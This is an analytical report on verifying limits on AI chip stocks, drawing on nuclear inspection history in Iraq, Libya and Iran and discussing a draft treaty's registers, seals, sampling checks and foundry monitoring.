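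Inspectors therefore need to read each dead module's identifier and confirm that the module doesn't work before they watch someone destroy it, because shredded circuit boards could have come from anything. If the chip is too damaged for its identifier to be read electronically, a laboratory can open the package and examine the fuses. With item accounting, an owner can write off each identifier only once, so showing the same dead chip to two teams of inspectors wouldn't account for a second missing chip.

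A chip may also be only partly broken. A module with one bad memory stack might still do useful work, and a manufacturer may repair a returned module and sell it again. The simplest rule is to count every chip towards the limit until an inspector has seen it destroyed. Honest owners would lose a little of their allowance to dead hardware, which would give them a reason to hand it over promptly.

A large operator legitimately needs thousands of spares. They are easy to lose track of because technicians take them from a shelf at short notice and put failed parts in their place. If the log is a few weeks behind, the balance will show gaps even when no chips are missing, and an owner could hide a real loss among them. Scanning each identifier whenever a module is installed or removed would keep the gaps small.

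Resale can also break the chain of custody. Each sale should produce two matching entries, one for chips sent and one for chips received. If the buyer is in a country outside the agreement, the second entry may never appear, and an owner could "sell" chips to a foreign company it secretly controls. Leasing causes honest confusion. A finance company may own a rack that a cloud company keeps in its building and an AI developer uses, and each might assume another has declared it. An agreement can avoid this by making whoever physically holds the chips responsible for declaring them.

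Chips made before anyone secured the records will remain a weak spot for years. If TSMC published its first root in January 2027, it could not prove that nobody had altered the records before then. If the world's computing power kept growing at its recent rate of 2.6 times a year, older chips would make up 38% of it after one year (1 ÷ 2.6) and 15% after two. But a halt on new chips would freeze that share. The number of older chips also falls only as they fail, so a stock hidden in 2025 does not become easier to find as the rest of the world buys more.

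The hardest case is a state that controls its own foundry. China's SMIC makes chips for Huawei, and a government able to direct both companies, the customs service and the largest buyers could make all the entries in the balance agree. Outsiders have little to compare those entries with. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped 150,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in each quarter of 2025, with a range of 125,000 to 175,000, but warns readers not to take such ranges "too literally." Even taken literally, the range leaves an uncertainty of 25,000 chips either way for one Chinese chip model in one quarter. That many chips is about 19,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for a 10<sup>27</sup>-operation run.

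Imported parts would still provide an outside check. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three makers of high-bandwidth memory, none of them Chinese, so foreign delivery records could set an upper limit on how many advanced accelerators China could build. That limit already has to allow for memory that Chinese companies stockpiled earlier, and it would no longer hold once China made enough memory of its own. To account for all the chips made in such a country, inspectors would need to record identifiers inside the factory as the chips came off the test machines.

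## What happened when inspectors looked for other equipment kept in storage?

Inspectors rarely found stored nuclear equipment by searching for it. Most of what Iraq hid was discovered because someone who knew about it talked. Intelligence services intercepted a delivery to Libya at sea, and the Libyan government later handed over the rest. Iran declared its surplus machines and let inspectors monitor them, which worked until Iran stopped cooperating.

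Most of this equipment was for gas centrifuges. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. One machine does little enrichment, so a plant runs thousands of them. A crated centrifuge is as hard to detect as a crated accelerator, and it emits no radiation if it has never held uranium.

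### A barrel in a Baghdad garden

Mahdi Obeidi ran Iraq's centrifuge programme until the 1991 Gulf War, after which the UN sent inspectors to dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons work. Obeidi took his drawings, reports and hardware home, according to *The Bomb in My Garden* (Peake, 2004), a review of his memoir for a CIA journal. He buried them under a rosebush in his back yard, and the hardware included some of the parts that are hardest to make (The Washington Times, 2003). The cache also held a complete set of workable blueprints, according to *Nuclear*, a chapter of the 2004 report by the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

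The barrel stayed hidden for 12 years, although UN inspectors worked in Iraq for much of the 1990s and came back in 2002. Obeidi lied to them as instructed, and came forward only after foreign troops had occupied Baghdad. David Kay, a former UN inspector, said that neither he nor his successors could have found it.

It remains unclear how far Obeidi was following orders. He reportedly had approval from Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and weapons chief, but ISG could not show that the government still knew about the cache, let alone planned to use it. Fox News' *White House, U.N. Nuke Agency Differ on Iraq Centrifuge Find* reports that the White House said the find supported its claim that Iraq had concealed weapons programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, took it as proof that Iraq had never revived its nuclear programme. A hidden stock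 of chips could lead to the same dispute, since inspectors can't tell from the crates who ordered them hidden or why.

Iraq's larger hoard also came to light through an insider. After Kamel defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents and 17 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. Inspectors also seized carbon fibre and centrifuge parts from a chicken farm. In August 2003, a second scientist told ISG about enrichment equipment and papers he had hidden near his home.

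Inspectors caught one hidden stock directly. In May and June 1991, Iraq moved machinery for electromagnetic separation, an older way to enrich uranium, to hide it from them. Acting on American intelligence, inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of it away from a military site near Fallujah. Iraq admitted to the programme soon afterwards. But the machinery included magnets several metres across, which are far easier to recognise than a truckload of crated servers.

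Searching Iraq was difficult even when outsiders controlled the whole country. In November 2003, the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) sent 61 people to stay for three days at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, where they surveyed 106 structures. They still couldn't rule out that equipment or documents were hidden in flooded basements and damaged buildings. ISG concluded that, without good human sources, further searches of such dangerous places would be "speculative".

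### Libya's unopened boxes

Libya bought its centrifuges through a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's centrifuge work. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Libya received 20 complete centrifuges of a basic type and parts for 200 more in 1997. It later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type, whose parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002. The advanced parts were "boxed and unopened" when inspectors examined them in January 2004, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004). Libya could not have assembled centrifuges from them, because it had not yet received any of the rotating parts.

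By then, outsiders knew about the purchases. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003) reports that American and British intelligence learned in late September 2003 that a freighter from Dubai, the *BBC China*, was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. The ship's German owner helped divert it to Italy. Agents found the parts on board, although the manifest did not list them, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Uranium kit seizure pushed Libya to come clean* (2004). George Tenet, then CIA director, said in 2004 that American spies had penetrated Khan's network, so the tip probably came from people too.

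Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. The seizure may have helped, but Libya had already been in secret talks for six months. Even the search of one ship missed another container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. Libya itself reported the container to the IAEA.

Libya had also hidden a plant for converting uranium ore into other compounds. The plant came in modules, which began arriving in 1986, though most came in 1994, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004). Libya stored the modules in various places around Tripoli and assembled most of them in 1998. Inspectors first saw them in December 2003, at least nine years after most had arrived.

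Investigators found equipment outside Libya by tracing the purchases. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the interception led to a raid in Johannesburg, which uncovered a system built to operate 1,000 centrifuges. Other equipment, from a 1991 deal, had stayed in storage in Dubai after a UN embargo on Libya. The IAEA learned of Libya's early dealings with Khan only in 2007, from members of the network. Iranian scientists said they had seen and received some of the Dubai equipment. A verifier looking for hidden chips could likewise search the owner's country and miss chips stored abroad.

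The Arms Control Association's 2004 news article *IAEA* reports that Libya said it had not received some of the centrifuge components it had ordered. An American official said the suppliers might have cheated Libya, the missing parts might have gone back to the sender, or someone else might have them. Comparing the number of chips made with the number declared could likewise show that some were missing without showing what had happened to them.

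Checking what Libya had declared was slow but much simpler. Libya took several months to rearrange its 6,367 drums of uranium concentrate so that inspectors could count them. The inspectors then tested 160 drums chosen at random. If 2% of the drums had been fake, the sample would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one fake.

### Iran's monitored store

Iran's surplus centrifuges were the closest nuclear equivalent to a declared dormant stock of chips. Under its 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It stored the other 13,000 or so at Natanz, its main enrichment site, and could take machines out only to replace broken ones.

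The IAEA monitored the store by maintaining continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that the stored items have not been moved or changed. Inspectors count the machines once, seal the store so that any later opening can be detected, and install cameras. On return visits, they check the seals and watch the recordings. If both are intact, the original count still holds. If the record has a gap, they have to count again, and the new count covers only the machines the owner shows them.

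The arrangement depended on Iran's continued consent. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the footage and removed the cameras in June 2022. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and their key parts, and could not restore it. Inspectors could still count machines installed in declared enrichment plants, but they couldn't tell how many more Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

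The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites by Israel and the United States in June 2025 made matters worse. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that, as of 13 November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but that the IAEA doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

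Iran says that it will resume full cooperation when conditions allow but that monitoring talks can't proceed while it is under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). An owner of declared chips might make the same argument, because an attacker could use the list of warehouses given to inspectors to choose targets.

### How each store came to light

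| Equipment | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic machinery | About a month | The objects, seen on trucks after an intelligence tip |
| Iraq's larger centrifuge hoard | Four years | A person, through Kamel's defection |
| Obeidi's barrel | 12 years | A person, Obeidi himself |
| The second scientist's cache | Since the 1990s | A person, the scientist himself |
| Libya's advanced centrifuge parts | Less than a year | Purchasing evidence, probably with help from people in the network |
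| Libya's basic centrifuges | Six years | Libya's own disclosure |
| Libya's conversion plant | Nine years or more | Libya's own disclosure |
| Iran's surplus centrifuges | Never hidden | Iran's declaration |

Seven hidden stores in two countries are a very small sample, and they are not independent, because the 2003 invasion led to the discovery of two and Libya's decision to disarm revealed three. The table leaves out stores that nobody has found, so it can't show how often hiding works. If anything, including them would make searching look less effective, because inspectors didn't find them either.

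Iraq after the invasion is the closest to a fair test of whether searches can find hidden equipment, because the government could no longer obstruct them. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) examined hundreds of sites, but it got both of the caches of enrichment technology that it describes from the scientists who had hidden them, and more may still be buried.

The wider record is somewhat better. Baker finds that the early system of nuclear inspections, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. Its stronger replacement had no known major failures when he reviewed it in 2023, though that doesn't rule out undetected violations. It gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites, but they still rely on tips from national intelligence agencies.

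Insiders may also speak too late to stop a breakout. Kamel talked only after he had left Iraq, and Obeidi waited until the government had fallen. A large stock of chips could finish a forbidden run within months. Rewards might bring some people forward sooner. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. A reward like this might persuade a freight clerk in Dubai, but probably not a scientist who fears for his family.

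### Where chips differ from centrifuges

Centrifuge parts are suspicious in themselves because few buyers have a lawful use for them, but accelerators have so many lawful uses, numbering in the millions, that a shipment may look innocent even with an accurate manifest. Purchases of ordinary goods can also be misread, as happened with Iraq's orders for aluminium tubes. In 2002, the American government presented the tubes as evidence of a new centrifuge programme. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) found no such programme and concluded that the tubes were for 81-millimetre rockets. It attributed their suspiciously tight specifications partly to officials' fear of their superiors.

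Chips are also easier to trace because TSMC makes most leading accelerators, whereas Khan's network obtained Libya's equipment from companies in 13 countries. Obeidi argued that secret nuclear programmes have a weak spot because "they need international complicity". This also applies to a country that has to import its chips, but much less to one with its own chip factories.

Uranium also leaves traces that computation does not. Inspectors wiped surfaces on Libya's centrifuges and found particles of enriched uranium, which they eventually traced to the centrifuges' earlier use abroad. They found no uranium on the conversion plant, which supported Libya's statement that it had never run the plant with uranium. Without a trustworthy log, no similar test can show whether an accelerator trained a forbidden model or answered customers' questions. Centrifuges also need uranium gas, and Libya had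 sought 20 tonnes of it but received only about two. An accelerator needs only electricity and data, which are much easier to get.

A useful stock of chips would be harder to hide than Obeidi's barrel, which held only samples and plans. Iraq would still have had to build thousands of centrifuges. Even 20,000 H100s would fill 2,500 server crates, so more people would probably know about them. But the servers would be ready to install, while Libya's boxes lacked the most important parts.

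Chips also lose value faster than centrifuges. Libya was still buying centrifuges based on early European designs in 1997, and at least one of the casings it received had been in use in the supplier's country until 1987. If chips keep improving by today's factor of 1.37 a year, a stock hidden for 12 years, as long as Obeidi's barrel, would keep about 2% of its value (1 ÷ 1.37<sup>12</sup>). If they improve by 6% a year, as Rahman assumes under the draft treaty, it would keep about half.

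## Why does verification effort move to the moment chips are acquired?

Inspectors can check an AI chip most reliably between its final factory test and its first delivery, because it is still in one of a few known buildings and a company other than its future owner is counting it. After delivery, inspectors depend more and more on what the owner shows them. Checks at acquisition are therefore the best basis for a limit on chip stocks, but they don't cover chips sold before the checks began, and they fail where inspectors can't enter the factory.

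The argument for putting the effort there has four steps:

1. A stored chip gives outsiders almost no sign of where it is.
2. Once inspectors lose track of a chip, they can't recover the lost evidence later.
3. Nearly all leading accelerators come from a few factories.
4. A check therefore costs least and reveals most before the first delivery.

Chips stored in crates are hard to detect because they give off nothing that a satellite or power meter can pick up. A large cluster might be detectable once its owner switches it on, but that warning could come too late. The main exception is that someone who knows about the crates could reveal them, but verifiers can't rely on that happening in time.

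An inspector who finds a missing chip years later can still match its identifier to its factory record, so the claim about lost evidence is too strong. The inspector won't know where the chip was or what it computed in the meantime, but that matters less for a stock limit, which mostly concerns how many chips a party holds now. The lasting problem is chips that are never found, and Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find. A recount after a gap in monitoring covers only what the owner presents, as happened with Iran's centrifuges.

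Chip manufacturing is concentrated enough to monitor, at least outside China. Scher and colleagues say TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three plants run the process used for most AI chips of 2025. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or below, and suggests it might be fairly easy to establish the total number of leading chips by watching those production lines.

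It is less clear whether factory checks take the least labor. If the supply chain has 40 plants that matter and ten inspectors work full-time at each, the checks take 400 working years of labor a year. Finding a single store of chips among America's 24,000 storage businesses takes about 22,800 visits. If six inspectors spend a day on each visit, the search takes 136,800 working days, or about 620 working years. The two totals are not very different, but the search covers only one country and one kind of building, and inspectors have to repeat it if the chips might have moved, whereas factory inspectors see every chip that passes through their plants.

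The buyer and seller also both count the chips at the first sale. The seller wants payment for every chip, and the buyer doesn't want to pay for missing ones, so both have a reason to get the number right. They can still collude, but once the chips are in the buyer's warehouse, only the buyer counts them.

### From wafer to destruction

At the foundry, inspectors can compare several independent signs of production. Baker describes instruments that record output on the chip-making machines, checks on purchases of raw materials, and permanent monitoring of everything that leaves through the gates. Inspectors would also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. An operator would have to evade all of these checks to make chips secretly.

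The chip then goes to a packaging plant, which combines it with its memory, and on to a server maker. From there it can reach the final customer by many routes. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Many more buy through distributors, only a few of which are large. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer and instead supply resellers, including many small ones around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip's full paper trail through this network is not feasible under current export rules.

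| Stage | Where the chip could be | Evidence available | Result of missing a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making and testing the silicon | Fewer than 20 plants | Identifier, test log, machine output | The chip is absent from every later record |
| Packaging | A few plants, mostly TSMC's | Counts of processors, memory stacks and rejects | Memory deliveries may still reveal a large gap |
| Server assembly | A few large makers and some smaller ones | Build records that link chips to machines | Inspectors know the last holder |
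| Sale and first delivery | A few large distributors, many resellers | Invoices, freight papers, the goods themselves | Inspectors can question the last seller |
| Declared store | Sites on a register | Seals, cameras, sampled crates | The next inventory may reveal the loss |
| Hidden store | Up to a million buildings in the US alone | Mostly tips | Possibly nobody ever finds it |
| Data centre | 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 100 kilowatts worldwide | Power, heat, logs, staff | Use may give the chip away |
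| Destruction | A few sites, if the rules say so | The dead module and a witness | A working chip leaves the count for good |

The data-centre figure is an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. The factory figure comes from Scher and Thiergart and covers only the plants that make the silicon.

Mistakes do the most harm when a chip is made and when it is destroyed. If a foundry never records a chip, no later inventory will show it as missing. If a witness certifies the destruction of a chip that still works, the chip is taken off the list and its owner no longer has to account for it. If a chip is lost between those two points, investigators at least have a name and a date to start from.

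The supply chain is concentrated only until servers leave their manufacturer, which is earlier than "first delivery" suggests. After that, an agreement would have to make every reseller register its stock and report each sale. Current American law requires much less. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips.

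### Tracking chips instead of data centres

In an appendix to their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart give three arguments for tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres. One is that nobody can reliably detect every site that matters. A state could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each, and even if that made training 30% more expensive, a government could afford it. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. After five years at that rate, a site would need only about a tenth of the electricity for the same computing power (1 ÷ 1.6<sup>5</sup>).

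Their next argument is that chips are closer to what an agreement is meant to control. They cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI in 2024, though the share has probably fallen since. Under a rule about data centres, foreign inspectors would enter buildings that run a government's classified networks and often find no accelerators. The argument is stronger for stored chips, because a rule about data centres might not cover a warehouse.

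The third argument is that the supply chain is narrow. Scher and Thiergart still want governments to monitor data centres as well, and think such monitoring may be enough for domestic rules, where the likely offender is a company rather than a state.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, nobody can add to a hidden stock of dormant chips by buying more. Inspectors then need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, and each chip they find permanently reduces the stock.

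This holds only if monitored chips stay monitored, because an owner who reports working chips as dead can build up a new hidden stock without buying anything. Finding the existing chips may also take a long time, since those that inspectors miss at the start can stay hidden for as long as they last. Koopmanschap and Barten rate finding hidden capacity as the task most likely to fail, and warn that if it does, inspectors will monitor only the chips that owners choose to show. They consider control of acquisition more dependable, but don't think it can replace the search.

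Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published plans for AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking. Only three list inspections of the chip factories, which is odd given how much the argument relies on those factories.

### What the draft by Scher and colleagues requires

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty with the most detailed rules on holding chips. They want to stop the development of superintelligence, so they accept more intrusion than a less worried government would.

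Their rules apply to a "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected at over 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same task. The definition applies whether or not the chips are running. Two crated eight-chip H100 servers in a warehouse are exactly at the limit, a third would exceed it, and a single GB300 rack is far above it.

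Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a forbidden run would take. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5) = 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or two years

to reach the size at which the draft bans training. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many.

A government that joined would have these duties for chips in its territory:

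| Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Find all covered clusters and move them into declared sites | 120 days |
| Submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and identifiers | 120 days, then an update at least every 90 days |
| Announce any transfer of AI chips and wait for approval | At least 14 days ahead |
| Treat broken and surplus chips as working ones | Until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction |
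| Open a suspected site to a challenge inspection | 24 hours after the governing council calls for one |

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the manufacture of the processor and memory to installation at a declared site. Factories that inspectors can't track would have to stop making AI chips. The council could cap yearly production so that no country builds up a reserve it could use after leaving the agreement. Of the draft's measures, this cap most directly addresses declared dormant stocks.

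The 24-hour deadline is a big improvement on the 120 hours the chemical weapons treaty can allow. Emptying a warehouse of 617 GB300 racks within a day would take a truck every half hour, and officials from another member country could inspect each truck as it left. But the council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its founding members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own warehouses. Each side would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

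The 16-chip limit also leaves a gap, because an owner could keep 20,000 H100s in lots of 16 at 1,250 addresses. The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to escape the rules, but it doesn't require anyone to register smaller sets. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every sale above one H100-equivalent, but left this out because they expect few loose chips. The looser rule may be enough to prevent large training runs, but a limit on a country's total holdings would need the stricter one.

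### The chips already sold

Scher and colleagues reject an agreement that tracks only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the world's computing power. Such an agreement would be much easier to run, and its supporters could argue that older chips would soon make up a small part of the total.

The process starts with baseline declarations, in which each owner reports its chips to its government and each government reports to the others. Scher and colleagues propose checking these reports against several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders. International inspectors could examine samples of the records. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel. This argument is convincing for Nvidia chips, but less so for chips that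 a country makes itself.

Under their plan, inspectors would be watching every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take up to two years, which seems to conflict with the draft's 120-day limit.

This order makes sense for running clusters, since large ones are the easiest to find, but less sense for crated hardware. The 123 GB300 racks that match 20,000 H100s are large enough to belong in the first day's group, yet they could be in a corner of a warehouse that nobody has listed. They weigh about 220 tonnes with their crates, so ten trucks could move them. An owner with 120 days could send one truck every 12 days.

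The plan would send inspectors to the major data centres on the first day, with aircraft overhead, to stop anyone from removing chips. A freeze on moving stored chips, with inspectors at known warehouses such as Amazon's, would be a sensible addition. Even that might come too late, because governments would negotiate for months beforehand and owners would know that an agreement was coming. Scher and colleagues therefore want intelligence agencies to start locating chips before the agreement takes effect.

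#### Amnesties

An official who discovers an undeclared warehouse in the second year, after the deadline has passed, must either confess to a violation or keep quiet, and keeping quiet may look safer. An amnesty would let the official report the chips without punishment, and it would also help a new government that inherits a hidden stock. After Libya decided to disarm, it reported a container of centrifuge parts that had arrived late.

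The draft's article on existing chips has no amnesty. An unlimited one would let an owner hide chips for years and declare them the day before inspectors arrived. To prevent most of this, the amnesty should end for a site once inspectors have asked about it, and the terms should get worse over time. For example, owners might keep any chips they declare in the first six months but have to surrender those they declare later. Repeated extensions would undo this, because owners would learn to wait for the next one.

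#### Paying for disclosure

Governments could also buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to those who move them to a monitored site. Take a company with three H100 servers, or 24 chips, worth about $750,000 at 2025 prices. Suppose that if it hides them, it has a 20% chance of being caught, losing the chips and paying a fine of the same value. Hiding them is then worth:

0.8 × $750,000 − 0.2 × $750,000 = $450,000

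An offer of more than 60% of the chips' value should persuade an owner who cares only about money, but it would not persuade a government preparing for breakout.

Scher and colleagues' ratings follow this pattern. They consider compensation very useful for collecting domestic clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and only somewhat useful at 1,000, and they give it no role at 10,000 or more. They say it can't be relied on for checking on another country, whatever the cluster size. They rate whistleblowers as more useful for checking on another country than for finding chips at home. Their draft would offer informants and their families asylum, safe travel documents and protection from retaliation.

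#### What owners would keep

Under the draft, people who bought chips legally before the rules would mostly keep them. Large data centres would stay where they are, with monitoring added. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If the American government took chips outright, the Constitution would require it to pay for them.

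Negotiators who set a stock limit must also decide what to do with a country that is already over it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the major powers scrap dozens of warships. Destroying the surplus chips would be safest, because an owner who only sealed them in a warehouse could install them if the agreement collapsed. But destroying them would be very expensive, so negotiators might prefer to set the limit at what each side already has. That would reward whichever country had bought the most chips before the talks.

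### Keeping track of a declared store

Recounting a whole store is slow, so it is worth keeping a store verified once inspectors have checked it. The rules would start with a register of permitted stores. Baker's version allows chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Keeping accelerators anywhere else would itself be a violation, so inspectors who found some in an unregistered warehouse wouldn't need to prove what the owner meant to do with them.

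Baker wrote this scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, and calls it "not a policy suggestion". At a storage site, it would include:

- visits in which inspectors pick identifiers at random from the store's list and ask to see those chips
- searches for chips that aren't on the list, with someone watching the exits so that staff can't move crates out of a room before inspectors reach it
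- a check of the building against its plans, to find hidden rooms
- video cameras that run between visits

A minimum stay would make the random checks harder to dodge. Without one, a manager who can't produce a chip can say that it left yesterday. If every chip has to stay for, say, two weeks after its arrival is registered, inspectors who come within that time know it should be there.

Seals reduce the work between visits, as they did at Iran's centrifuge store. A seal is a tag or loop with a unique mark that nobody can open and close again without leaving damage. Inspectors have to examine the back and sides of the container as well as the lid. Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA as using more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites worldwide. A store of 100,000 H100s has 12,500 crates, so sealing each one would take more than half as many seals as the IAEA uses worldwide.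 The same computing power in GB300 racks would need only 617 seals. Sealing whole rooms instead of crates would take fewer seals, but inspectors would have to recount a whole room if its seal were broken.

Cameras have become less trustworthy now that AI can produce convincing live video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key, and placing each one in view of another. Nuclear inspectors also have a system that combines cameras with laser scanners, which detect movement across a boundary around the stored items, so someone faking the video would also have to defeat the scanners.

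Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that would work well on unpowered chips. The verifier picks a serial number at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. Staff there examine it and send it back. As with opening crates, 59 requests would probably expose a loss of 5% of the chips. The method proves that the owner still has the chip, but not that it was in the right warehouse, because two days is long enough to fetch it from another city.

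Baker suggests making owners store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete, as an alternative to witnessed destruction. Storage would be a poor choice under a stock limit, because stored chips last for years and may never become obsolete if the agreement stops new designs.

Avellar and Grunewald cite a study that inspectors can use as a rough benchmark for the failures owners report. At an American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s, technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year, or about five. With so few replacements, the true rate could be quite different elsewhere.

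### Where the argument is weakest

China's own chip factories are the biggest problem. Outsiders know where they are but can't go in. Secret factories are less of a worry, since Koopmanschap and Barten reasonably doubt that anyone could build one for frontier chips today. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop China's factories from making AI chips, but somebody would have to persuade China to comply, and the draft includes little about how to do that. Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

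Arms control offers a precedent for inspecting a rival's factories. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of certain plants and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Accelerator modules fit in the boot of a car, so inspectors at a chip plant would need to check every vehicle, and probably count the chips inside the plant as well. China might agree to that if its inspectors had the same rights in the United States as American inspectors had in China, but nobody has tested its willingness.

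Relying on a few foundries also has risks outside China. TSMC is in Taiwan, whose status China disputes, and a war or blockade could halt both production and record-keeping. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, without being a party to the treaty on which the inspections are based. China would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for chips. If advanced factories spread to more countries, inspectors would have more places to watch, although Koopmanschap and Barten think this is unlikely in the next few years.

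Concentration gives power to whoever controls the checks. Under the draft, the United States and China could each veto decisions of the technical body that approves transfers, and so hold up the other's deliveries. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and want several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would prevent one country from acting alone against an owner, but one country could still block everything.

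Foundries would worry about trade secrets, since production counts reveal how many chips fail and how much each customer is buying. Publishing only fingerprints of the records would keep those figures private. A warehouse holds fewer secrets than a data centre, because chips that have never run contain no models or customer data, though its address may still be sensitive. Baker replies that nearly all countries disclose their nuclear energy sites and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. States accepted those risks because they feared nuclear war, and few governments are that worried about AI yet.

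Delays would be the main burden on lawful buyers. If the 14-day notice kept one GB300 rack idle for two extra weeks, the owner would lose about $145,000 in rent at October 2026 prices (72 chips × $6.01 × 336 hours). A buyer who plans deliveries months ahead can give notice early and lose almost nothing. Urgent repairs are harder to plan for, so operators would need an approved stock of spares at each site. Koopmanschap and Barten did not assess commercial costs, and admit that these costs could stop an agreement before any technical problem does.

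The inspections themselves could be cheap. Baker uses this formula for the number of chips that inspectors must examine to have a probability p of noticing that M chips are missing from a list of N:

ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M ÷ N)

If 20,000 chips were missing from a listed stock of 20.7 million, about as many as companies had sold worldwide by late 2025, inspectors would have a 90% chance of discovering that at least one was gone by checking about 2,400 at random. For comparison, the IAEA makes about 2,900 inspections a year, each covering many items. So few checks are enough because inspectors already have a list to sample from, but sampling can't include a chip that was never listed.

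A register of chips may be quick to set up and still contain false entries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a register that tracks chips from manufacture to destruction as feasible in the near term, and Scher and Thiergart think one could be ready in under a year. But Avellar and Grunewald give document checks their lowest rating for effectiveness, because owners can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. They expect such checks to work only against people of low to moderate skill.

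Avellar and Grunewald rate physical visits as highly effective, but visits can fail. In the Supermicro case, according to the indictment, one of the accused posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors looked at the replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who meets the inspectors against a list sent in advance, and testing whether the equipment works. Inspectors who did both would have had a good chance of exposing the replicas, but would not have learned where the real servers had gone.
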